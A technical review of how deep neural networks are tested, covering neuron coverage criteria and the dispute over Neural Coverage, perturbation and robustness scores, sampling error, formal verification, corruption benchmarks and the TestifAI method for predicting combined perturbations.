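### What a coverage criterion needs

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets out three properties that software testers expect of a coverage criterion. Adding tests must never lower the score, since a new test cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised. The order of the tests must not affect the score; otherwise, two teams with the same tests could report different figures. The score must also have a known maximum, so that a team can set a target and decide when to stop.

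Any criterion that counts filled cells has all three properties. A cell stays filled once a test has filled it, the order of the tests does not affect which cells are filled, and the count cannot exceed the total number of cells. This holds only for a fixed network, because further training changes the activations and the same tests can then score lower.

Full coverage is not always a helpful target, because impossible combinations can put it out of reach and an easy criterion can let tests reach it too soon. Yuan and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 training images alone can give 100% neuron coverage of a ResNet network at a threshold of 0.2, after which the measure cannot guide further testing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is often impractical for ordinary software too, where developers settle for targets that are achievable and worth the effort.

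### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid dividing activations into on and off at all. They drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It describes the continuous output of each neuron precisely.
2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It analyses how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to the density of that distribution, so that rare activations matter.
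5. It can incorporate knowledge from the training data.
6. A computer can calculate it with fast matrix operations.
7. A program can update it cheaply when new inputs arrive.
8. It has no settings, such as thresholds, for the user to choose.

Neural Coverage (NLC) is a criterion presented at a leading software engineering conference in 2023. The paper that introduced it compared twelve earlier criteria against eight requirements and found that none met them all. By the paper's assessment, NLC meets all eight.

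NLC starts from the covariance of two neurons i and j, which measures how far their outputs o vary together over the test set:

s<sub>ij</sub> = E[(o<sub>i</sub> − E[o<sub>i</sub>]) × (o<sub>j</sub> − E[o<sub>j</sub>])]

E stands for the average over the inputs. If i and j are the same neuron, the formula gives the variance of that neuron's output, which measures how widely the output spreads. For a layer of m neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all m² entries. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

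The variance of a neuron's activations can fall when new tests produce activations close to the average. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron with activations of +10 and −10 on two tests, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did.

Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem and updated the score only when a test would raise it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the pair ±10 comes first, the score is 100 and the program discards ±5. If ±5 comes first, the score is 25, then rises to 62.5 when ±10 is added, and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet.

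NLC also has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues did not want to set one because no amount of testing can rule out wrong answers. They advised developers to make the score as high as they can, which leaves a team without a stopping point.

Kim and colleagues raise two further objections to the formula. First, a sum of absolute values hides the structure of the correlations. If three neurons each have a variance of 4, the sum is 16 whether neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the others or neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, with all other covariances zero. Second, the sum includes every covariance twice but every variance only once. This can produce odd results. If two neurons have outputs of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on two tests, the formula gives 1. Adding tests with outputs of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) completes the four on-off combinations but halves the value to 0.5.

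As an alternative, Kim and colleagues suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs occupy. It distinguishes the two three-neuron cases, with values of 56 and 48, but it is slower to calculate and can still fall when tests are added. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, it would also be zero if the test set had fewer than 2,049 inputs or if any neuron stayed off for every input.

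The other objection is that the score adds all the layers together. In all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score depends little on the rest of the network. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

### The experiments behind the dispute

Nobody knows the true coverage of a test set, so Yuan and colleagues compared three sets whose ranking they thought obvious. The first was the ordinary test set. The second was the same size but contained many copies of 100 test images with slight random noise added, and the third contained ten times as many noisy copies. They expected the ordinary set to score highest and the smaller noisy set lowest. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, NLC rose above its value on the training data by 1.03 for the ordinary set, 0.47 for the larger noisy set and 0.05 for the smaller one. Multisection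 coverage with ten sections rose by 9%, 41% and 40% respectively, which suggests that it responds more to noise than to variety.

They also expected adversarial examples, which reveal more faults, to score higher than ordinary test images. NLC, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage all scored them higher. As a control, they perturbed 1,000 images in the same way but kept only changes that left the network's answers unchanged. NLC scored these images below the full test set for every network and attack, as expected, but boundary and strong activation coverage did not do so in any setting.

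Kim and colleagues dispute the expected orders themselves. They argue that high fault detection need not mean high coverage, because a test set made up entirely of rare cases can reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary situations untested. This argument is convincing, but their counterexamples are weaker. In one, they made 101 faulty versions of a network and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44 and the harmlessly perturbed images exposed 46, a small difference. They also appear to have perturbed the whole test set, while Yuan and colleagues used only a tenth of it.

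In another counterexample, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced nearly the same average distribution of activations as the full test set. But an average can stay the same when images repeat, so this does not show that the copies are as varied as the test set.

Both sides agree that NLC can guide a search for errors. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly altered CIFAR-10 images and kept the altered versions that raised the NLC score. ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 resulting images, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 randomly altered images. A search guided by neuron coverage produced only 1,817 images, of which the network misclassified 1,063. Kim and colleagues call this part of the study properly designed.

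Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, which did worse than NLC in the original experiments, but the critics' main mathematical points are correct and easy to check. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. On the evidence so far, NLC is useful for generating tests but a poor basis for deciding that testing is complete.

### Transformers and language models

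Most of this work concerns image classifiers. Language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Their attention heads combine information from different tokens, and ordinary layers then process the result. An attention head outputs a list of numbers rather than a single activation, so a simple on-off threshold does not fit. *LeCov* (2024) instead summarises each list by its mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, and divides the range of each summary into sections, as in multisection coverage. It also includes criteria for ordinary neurons and for the uncertainty of the model's answers.

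Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on models including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They counted the outputs of the attention modules and of the ordinary layers as neurons, and averaged each activation over all the tokens in a text. Averaging gives one stable value per text, but a neuron that responds strongly to a single word in a long passage may look inactive.

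They left out neuron t-way coverage because the computation it requires grows exponentially. It does grow exponentially as t increases, but for pairs of neurons it grows only with the square of the layer's size, as it does for NLC, which they included. Pair coverage of a language model therefore seems feasible, but their results do not establish how well it would work.

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either slightly altered texts that it still classified correctly or altered texts that it misclassified. In models of the GPT-2 and Llama type, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless alterations and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. Across the criteria, they calculated that errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless alterations. Plain NLC fell whenever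 they added the harmful texts, and the version of NLC that updates only upwards depended on the order of the inputs. These two results independently support two of Kim and colleagues' objections.

The criteria did better at measuring variety. They ranked test sets in the expected order of diversity in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, and in the expected order of class balance in 30 of 33. However, the diversity comparison uses the same kind of noisy copies that Kim and colleagues criticised.

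Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the generation of 10,000 altered texts. Random alteration fooled the models 1,589 times, and using neuron coverage as a guide raised this only to 1,604. Combining neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage raised it to 2,045, which is 4.56 percentage points above random alteration. The combined search took about four and a half minutes on classification tasks and more than two hours on translation and summarisation.

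## Perturbation tests and robustness scores

A perturbation test, unlike a coverage figure, measures whether a network still answers correctly after a change to its input that should not affect the answer, such as haze over a traffic sign or a typing error in a question.

### Running a test

A perturbation test has four steps:

1. The developer chooses perturbations that the product is likely to meet, and several severity levels for each.
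2. Someone checks that the original label is still correct after the change.
3. A program runs the network on the original inputs and on the changed ones.
4. The program combines the results into a score.

Many benchmarks number their severity levels from 1 to 5, but the numbers have no common meaning. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" and finds that level 3 in one does not match level 3 in the other. Even within one program, the steps between levels are uneven. The paper proposes measuring the strength of each level by comparing the changed images with the originals, for example by pixel error or loss of local structure. A team can also report the settings, such as the blur radius in pixels.

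A mild perturbation can reduce a network's accuracy more than a severe one. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, a severe reduction in brightness lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest level of a blur that imitates frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest level. A team that tests only the highest level of the most dramatic perturbations could therefore miss the damaging ones.

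The label check is easy to neglect. A mirror image of a "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, and enough noise makes any sign unreadable, so a wrong answer on such images doesn't show a fault in the network. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, reports how much of the annotation is lost when a corruption alters the people to be counted. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the check by measuring a statistical distance between changed and original images. In one task, images with a distance of up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. But they also found recognisable and unrecognisable images with equal distances, so someone still has to look at samples.

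### Perturbation loss

The 2018 metrics paper by Cheng and colleagues takes the worst result for each input and averages over the inputs:

M = (1/|In|) × Σ min<sub>i</sub> [NN(T<sub>i</sub>(in, ε)) − NN(in)]

Here *In* is the test set, T<sub>i</sub> is the i-th perturbation and ε is its strength. NN(in) is the network's output for an input, such as its confidence that a picture shows a car. The minimum corresponds to the perturbation that lowers this output most. The paper's example applies three perturbations to a photograph of a car. The worst lowers the network's confidence from 0.91 to 0.69, so this image contributes −0.22 to the sum.

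The worst perturbation in that example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a deliberate attack. For each pixel, FGSM calculates whether a brighter or darker value would increase the network's error, then shifts the pixel by ε in that direction. The formula uses ε for the strength of every perturbation, although it might be an angle for a rotation and a pixel value for FGSM. The choice of strengths largely determines which perturbation is worst. Adding a perturbation to the list also cannot raise M, so two networks are comparable only if their developers used the same list and strengths.

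The toolkit reports perturbation loss separately for each perturbation, as an average and a maximum over the data set. Cheng and colleagues applied seven perturbations to a network that recognises German traffic signs. On one image of an "end of no overtaking zone" sign, Gaussian noise lowered the network's confidence from 100% to 16.6% and changed its answer. Over the whole data set, haze and fog had a maximum loss close to zero, while snow and FGSM caused losses large enough that Cheng and colleagues recommend improving the network. They do not give the density of the haze, so a loss near zero could mean either that the network copes well with haze or that the simulated haze was thin.

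A network's confidence can fall without changing its answer. The car in the first example still has a confidence of 0.69, and because the confidences of all classes add up to one, no other class can have more than 0.31. With the 43 classes of the traffic sign data, even 16.6% could be the highest value if the other 42 signs had about 2% each. Conversely, a network that chooses between two classes changes its answer when its confidence in the first falls by only 0.02, from 0.51 to 0.49.

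### What a single number leaves out

An average can conceal rare, large failures. Suppose that haze lowers a network's confidence by 0.9 on ten images out of 1,000 and has no effect on the others. The average loss is 0.009, the same as for a network that loses 0.009 on every image. The maximum loss distinguishes the two networks, at 0.9 for the first and 0.009 for the second. But the maximum depends on a single image, which may have a wrong label, and it would be the same whether ten images failed or 500. It also never falls as images are added to the test set.

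Arif and colleagues define the robustness score as the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under a given perturbation setting, regardless of its confidence. The score is easy to interpret, but it treats all errors alike, whether the network mistakes a van for a lorry or a pedestrian for empty road. It also includes errors that the network makes without any perturbation, so a score of 0.80 in fog is a small loss for a network with a clean accuracy of 0.82 but a large one for a network with 0.98. The score can also hide changes that cancel out. If blur makes 30 correct classifications wrong and 30 wrong ones correct, the score still equals the clean accuracy.

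Averaging over perturbations hides even more. Saxena and colleagues tested several models, including InternVL3.5-4B, which had a clean accuracy of 86.3%. At the mildest level, 27 of 42 corruptions lowered its accuracy by at most one percentage point. Across all 133 settings, however, 13 lowered it by more than a tenth of its clean value, and the worst lowered it by 30.5 points. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the largest drop and the share of settings with severe drops, which are more useful to a safety engineer than the mean.

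Some systems produce no output under a severe perturbation, so a score averaged only over the outputs they do produce makes them look more robust than they are. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested three programs that work out a vehicle's path from camera images. Under simple image corruptions, the classical program ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 37 of 63 runs. Two programs based on neural networks always returned a path, but under more realistic corruptions it was often more than 100 metres off. Thomas and colleagues report the share of usable runs first and the error second. They also note that a missing path can trigger a fallback, whereas a wrong one may reach the vehicle's controls without warning.

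### Sampling error

A robustness score is an estimate from a limited number of inputs. If the inputs are independent, the standard error of a score r on N inputs is √(r(1 − r)/N). For a score of 0.95 on 1,000 images, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.007. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 0.936 to 0.964. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

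Real images of bad weather are scarce enough that sampling error matters. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions Foggy Driving, a collection of only 101 real fog photographs. A score of 0.95 on 101 images has a standard error of 0.022 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 0.99. By contrast, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used 4,368 images for each distortion and level in *LAION-C*, a benchmark of artificial distortions, so that a difference of three percentage points between models would be statistically significant.

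The standard error formula relies on an approximation that fails for scores very close to one. Arif and colleagues give the rule that N should exceed 9r/(1 − r) when r is above one half, so a score of 0.95 requires more than 171 images and a score of 0.99 more than 891. Lack of independence is also a problem, because 1,000 consecutive frames from one drive show much the same scene and contain far less information than 1,000 separate photographs.

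By testing the same images clean and perturbed, developers can measure a fall in accuracy more precisely than they can measure either accuracy score. Suppose a network classifies 960 of 1,000 images correctly when they are clean and 950 when they are blurred. If the two results came from different images, the difference of 0.010 would have a standard error of 0.009 and could easily be chance. When the images are the same, the standard error depends on how many answers changed. If blur made 12 correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct, the standard error is only about 0.004, and the fall is probably real. This calculation requires the result for every image, so a team should keep those as well as the totals.

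If a team tests 216 perturbation settings, about 11 true scores would lie outside their 95% intervals by chance. The lowest measured score also tends to be lower than the true score for that setting, so the team should repeat that test on new images before acting on the result.

### Random corruption, attack and proof

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of robustness. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over changes such as noise or snow, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change, tailored to the network. The table compares tests of each kind with formal proof.

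| Method | Which changes it covers | If it finds an error | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | A sample of typical changes | The network fails on that input | Errors are probably rare among such changes |
| Attack | Changes that a search selects to cause an error | The network fails on that input | A better search might still find one |
| Formal proof | All changes of one input within a limit | The network fails on that input | No error exists if the proof is complete; the question stays open if time runs out |

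An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each may change by up to two grey levels in either direction, there are 5<sup>784</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>548</sup>. A tester who tries 10,000 of them at random and finds no error can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the possible images cause one. That is reassuring if the changes come from random sensor noise, but it is little protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one error that the sample missed.

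Many verifiers calculate the range of values that each neuron can take across all permitted images, rather than trying the images one by one. For example, let a neuron compute 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the neuron is on for every permitted image. The verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the correct class has a higher score than all others throughout the final ranges, the proof is complete. If the ranges are too wide to decide, the verifier can split the problem, for instance into one case where a neuron is on and one where it is off, and calculate tighter ranges for each. The number of cases can double with every split, which is why large networks are difficult to verify.

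*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of tools for verifying neural networks. A typical task consists of a network, one input image, a limit on how much the image may change and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines range calculations on graphics processors with splitting. Each proof covers only one image and the permitted changes to it, so proofs for 100 images do not establish anything about the next image the camera records.

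Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds at every step, so an image very close to the boundary between two classes can change class from one computer to another. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. If the outputs satisfied their conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's proof.

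For driving, the larger limitation is the kind of change a proof covers. A limit on each pixel's change suits slight noise but not fog, which changes most pixels strongly and together. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) argues that existing methods cover only a narrow subset of the ways an image can vary, and extends formal verification to camera movements. Its tests, which included a runway classifier, uncovered weaknesses to such movements.

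Engineers can also build the perturbation into the network. In *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, the team trained a small network to imitate the sensor's blur. This network takes four numbers describing a target's position, spread and intensity, and produces a 5 × 5 pixel patch. The team placed it in front of the detector and verified the two together, so the proof covers ranges of blur rather than independent changes to pixels. The proof applies only to the imitated blur, but the team considers the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise.

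Some verification tools trade certainty for scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that one method in the verifier NNV can handle larger networks and input ranges but provides only probabilistic guarantees. In a safety argument, such a result should count as statistical evidence, even if it comes from a verification tool.

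### Corruption benchmarks since 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which made perturbation tests comparable between research groups. It takes photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five severity levels. For each corruption, the tester adds up a network's error rates over the five levels and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

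ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means its corruption error was 23% lower than AlexNet's. Its error on clean images fell further, by 45%, from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated how much corruption raises each network's error above its clean error, and found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Most of the apparent gain in robustness came from better overall accuracy.

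The benchmark gives all 15 corruptions and all five levels equal weight. This is reasonable for comparing research models, but corruption robustness is defined as an average over real-world frequencies. A team whose cameras often fog up but never produce frosted glass effects should weight its own tests by how often each corruption occurs.

Scores have improved a great deal. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for an image network from Meta, compared with 22.7 to 40.0 for the other networks in its comparison. Li and colleagues question what such scores still measure. Modern networks learn from billions of web pictures, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so the corruptions are no longer new to them. Li and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as mosaics of small pictures and overlaid geometric shapes. The accuracy of 58 models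 varied far more on these images than on ImageNet-C. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

The criticism applies to ImageNet-C as a measure of how well networks handle conditions they haven't seen. For a product team, whether the network works in fog matters more than whether it has seen fog before, and training on foggy images is a sensible way to make it work. But the team must not train on images from the same fog program it later uses for testing, because the network may learn the program's quirks.

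Researchers still use ImageNet-C, now alongside other test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a way to make networks more robust, reports results on ImageNet-C, on a set with ten additional corruptions, and on ImageNet-3DCC, whose 12 corruptions take account of the three-dimensional scene.

### Synthetic and real weather

Simulated weather is easy to add to a picture and changes nothing else in it, so any fall in accuracy must come from the simulated change. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether the result holds in real weather.

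In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather images. They measured each network's performance on synthetic corruptions at severity level 3 and on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then calculated the correlation between the two across networks.

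| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones. That is fair for average performance and for snow, but overstated for fog and night. The correlation for fog is 0.349, so performance in synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Even a high correlation only helps to rank networks, and does not establish that a network which loses five points in synthetic snow will lose five in real snow.

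The physics of fog offers a plausible explanation for the weak result. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the Koschmieder model, which researchers used to add fog to a well-known set of street scenes, each pixel becomes a mixture:

foggy pixel = t × original pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e<sup>−βd</sup>

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.01 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 90% of its own colour and a car 100 metres away keeps 37%. The fog in ImageNet-C is a randomly generated cloud pattern that does not depend on distance. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet-C and still fail to detect the distant cars that matter most at high speed.

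Thomas and colleagues found that a more realistic simulation can reverse a comparison between programs. They corrupted one recorded drive in 115 ways and compared the two network-based programs, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 settings with simple image effects, but DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 settings with effects that account for the scene's geometry.

They then tested the programs on real drives. DROID-SLAM's error was smaller than DPVO's by 18.0 metres in simulated rain and 16.4 in real rain, and by 2.3 metres in simulated fog and 5.2 on a real winter drive. It was also smaller by 5.5 metres under a simulated change in light, but on a real evening drive DPVO's error was smaller by 10.9. The simulated and real tests agreed on the better program in two of three conditions. With only two programs, coin tosses would do at least that well half the time,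 so the agreement is weak evidence. The disagreement in the evening is a useful warning, although it too comes from one drive. The study also adds to the doubts about severity levels, because DROID-SLAM's error in simulated rain fell from 111.9 metres at level 1 to 87.9 at level 5.

Benchmark designers have begun to calibrate their simulations against real images. *CrowdCC* adjusts each level of rain and snow until selected image features fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather photographs. This checks only appearance, and *CrowdCC* leaves open whether rankings carry over to real weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving data set with three fog densities, advises validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. The most defensible practice at present is to find weaknesses in simulation, then confirm the important ones on real images and state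 the sampling error.

### Combining perturbations

Rain, darkness and motion blur often occur together, but most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time. TestifAI, the tool by Arif and colleagues, estimates robustness under combinations without running them all. With three perturbations at six levels each, where level 0 means no change, there are 6³ = 216 settings:

- 1 setting without any perturbation
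- 15 settings with one perturbation (3 perturbations × 5 levels)
- 75 settings with two (3 pairs × 25 combinations of levels)
- 125 settings with all three (5 × 5 × 5)

These figures ignore the order in which a program applies the perturbations. Order can matter because blurring smooths noise already in the image but not noise added afterwards. Counting each order separately would give 916 settings.

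A covering array could include every pair of levels in 36 tests, but it would not provide scores for the other 180 settings. TestifAI instead tests all perturbations singly and in pairs, then predicts the scores for triples. Arif and colleagues argue that one can multiply the scores if perturbations act independently. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three single perturbations, the predicted score for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

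This rule is wrong unless the network is perfect on clean inputs. Each single score includes the network's ordinary errors, so multiplying three scores counts those errors three times. For example, if three perturbations have no effect, each single score equals the clean accuracy, and so does the true score for the combination, but the product is lower. The table shows the rule applied to the five networks that Arif and colleagues tested.

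| Task | Clean accuracy, and true score with three harmless perturbations | Score by the product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.984 | 0.953 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.976 | 0.930 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.947 | 0.849 |
| Pairs of questions (QQP) | 0.912 | 0.759 |
| Objects in driving scenes (Roboflow) | 0.822 | 0.555 |

The corrected prediction is the clean accuracy *a* times the product of the shares of originally correct answers that stay correct under each perturbation. For three perturbations, this is r₁ × r₂ × r₃/a². With a clean accuracy of 0.95, the prediction in the first example rises from 0.504 to 0.558.

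The error also affects the proposed test for independence. For each setting, the test squares the difference between the measured score and the product, then divides by the sampling variance r(1 − r)/N. It compares the sum of the results with a chi-square distribution, which describes how large such a sum would be by chance. For two harmless perturbations of the driving scenes, the product is 0.676 and the true score 0.822. With 1,000 images, this single setting adds about 98 to the sum. A total above about 38 across the 25 settings of a pair is enough to reject independence, so the tester would reject it even though neither perturbation has any effect. The test can also miss a real interaction. With a clean accuracy of 0.95 and single scores of 0.9 and 0.8, independent effects would give 0.758. If the two perturbations made each other worse and the true score were 0.72, it would equal the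 product, and the test would find no interaction.

Even the corrected rule assumes that all images are equally fragile. Suppose that half the images are easy and always stay correctly classified, while blur and noise each cause errors on 40% of the hard half. The score is then 0.8 under either perturbation alone. Applying both leaves 36% of the hard images correct, so the combined score is 0.68, whereas multiplying the two single scores gives 0.64. Real test sets mix easy and hard images, so exact independence is probably rare.

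### Predicting triples from singles and pairs

TestifAI's main method trains a random forest instead of relying on the product rule. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which branches on conditions such as "blur above level 2". The forest is trained on the network's right and wrong answers in the single and paired tests, and then predicts the score for any combination. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7% for combinations of three and four perturbations, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network.

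The detailed results are good but less uniform. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the true score, and in two of the five tasks all were within 0.05. These figures cover all 216 settings, including the 91 used to train the forest. The hardest test is the region where all three perturbations are at level 3 or above, because all 27 of its settings are triples absent from the training data. In that region, the error in the average score reached 0.109 in one task, well above 7%.

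Predictions were more accurate for driving scenes and question pairs than for digits and small photographs, although the first two tasks had 1,000 inputs each and the other two had 10,000. Arif and colleagues argue that predictability depends less on the amount of data than on how regularly accuracy falls as perturbations accumulate.

The direction of the errors matters for safety, and the forest is likely to be too optimistic where conditions are worst. Each tree predicts the share of correct answers among the training results that match its questions. A forest averages these shares, so it can never predict a score lower than the lowest one it has seen. But scores tend to fall further with three perturbations than with two, and the harshest triples may lie below every measured pair. (The paper defines the error as predicted minus true score and describes a positive error as pessimistic.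 By that definition, a positive error is optimistic.)

Arif and colleagues chose the forest's settings by checking them against real results for triples, which a team trying to avoid running triples would not have. They also gave every tree the same data and made every perturbation available at each step, so almost nothing makes the 100 trees differ and the forest behaves much like a single tree.

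Skipping the 125 triples saves 58% of the runs in every task. Stopping tests early raised the saving to about 62–83% in four tasks and made no difference in the fifth. The program works through the inputs in batches of 100 and stops when accuracy changes by less than 0.005 between recent batches. Accuracy in a batch of 100 moves in steps of 0.01, so the program stops only when those batches have the same number of correct answers. This can happen by chance after a few hundred inputs. At 400 inputs, a score of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.011, compared with 0.002 for the full 10,000.

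Four perturbations give 1,296 settings, of which only 171, or 13%, involve fewer than three perturbations. Predictions from these 171 were about as accurate as those in the three-perturbation case. Arif and colleagues also found that starting with singles and pairs gave better predictions throughout than choosing the same number of settings at random from the whole space. The comparison is convincing because it leaves mostly the difficult combinations for their method to predict.

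Like pair coverage, this method can miss a failure that appears only when three perturbations occur together. Adding a modest number of triples to the training data improved the predictions for four perturbations at once. A team could start with the most severe triples that could plausibly occur when its product is used, where the forest's predictions are most likely to be too high.

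## Experiments on neuron coverage and faults

If test sets with higher neuron coverage revealed more faults, or if high coverage were a sign of a robust network, coverage would be an easy guide to testing because measuring it requires no labels. Researchers have tested both ideas since 2018, mostly on image classifiers. The results depend heavily on how they produced the test images and what they counted as a fault.

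### The DeepCT experiment

Ma and colleagues tested DeepCT, their tool for neuron t-way coverage, on two small networks that classify MNIST digits. One has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, and the other has five of 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84. Both classify just over 97.5% of the test images correctly.

Ma and colleagues began with random testing on 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly. They changed every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.15 in either direction, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and repeated this 10,000 times for each image. The first network misclassified altered versions of 194 images and the second misclassified altered versions of 178, which came to 266 different images. They excluded these because such fragile images would have inflated the later results, and drew 50 seed images from the remaining 734.

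For each seed, DeepCT worked through the network layer by layer. It picked an on-off combination of two neurons that no test had yet produced, wrote it as linear constraints, and used a solver to look for the smallest change to the seed that would produce that combination. DeepCT found adversarial examples within the 0.15 limit for all 50 seeds on both networks.

| Network and stage | Tests per seed | Neuron pairs with all four combinations | Adversarial share of tests |
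|---|---|---|---|
| First network, random noise | 10,000 | 2.3% | 0% |
| After layer 1 | 4,073 | 60% | 0.3% |
| After layer 2 | 6,768 | 77% | 2.2% |
| After layer 3 | 8,032 | 94% | 9.9% |
| Second network, random noise | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0% |
| After layer 1 | 8,547 | 47% | 1.9% |
| After layer 3 | 13,129 | 97% | 8.8% |
| After layer 5 | 13,351 | 98% | 10.0% |

Random testing scored zero because Ma and colleagues chose as seeds only images for which 10,000 random changes had already failed to cause an error. On the first network, random testing caused errors for about one in five of the original 1,000 images.

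The solver also had an advantage unrelated to coverage. Random changes to an image's 784 pixels mostly cancel out in a neuron's weighted sum. If all the weights have the same size w, random changes of up to 0.15 typically shift the sum by about 2.4w. A solver that moves every pixel by the full 0.15 in the most effective direction can shift it by almost 118w. Ma and colleagues compared DeepCT only with random noise, so their experiment doesn't show how much the coverage targets contributed. Measuring that would have required a second solver that searched for wrong answers directly.

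The reported figures suggest that coverage and errors did not rise together. In the first network, the tests for layer 1 raised coverage from 2% to 60%, but only about 12 of those 4,073 tests were adversarial. The tests for layer 3 added 17 percentage points of coverage, and about half of those tests were adversarial. A plausible reason is that layer 3 feeds directly into the final scores, so forcing an unusual combination there often changes the answer.

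The experiment shows that high coverage does not indicate that a network is robust. Both networks ended with more than 90% of their neuron pairs fully covered, and both failed on every seed. Ma and colleagues suggest that their results agree with the few-factors finding from ordinary software, but they tested only pairs of neurons, so they could not compare pairs with single neurons or triples. They acknowledge that the solver may be too slow for networks of practical size.

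### Coverage or the attack

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), another early paper, gave similar evidence for its four MC/DC-style criteria by showing that tests generated to satisfy them exposed unwanted behaviour.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers another explanation for such successes. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples lay throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were sparse. If adversarial examples are nearly everywhere, a program that alters images to reach new cells in that space will find some wherever it aims. The successes may therefore come from searching for adversarial examples rather than from increasing coverage.

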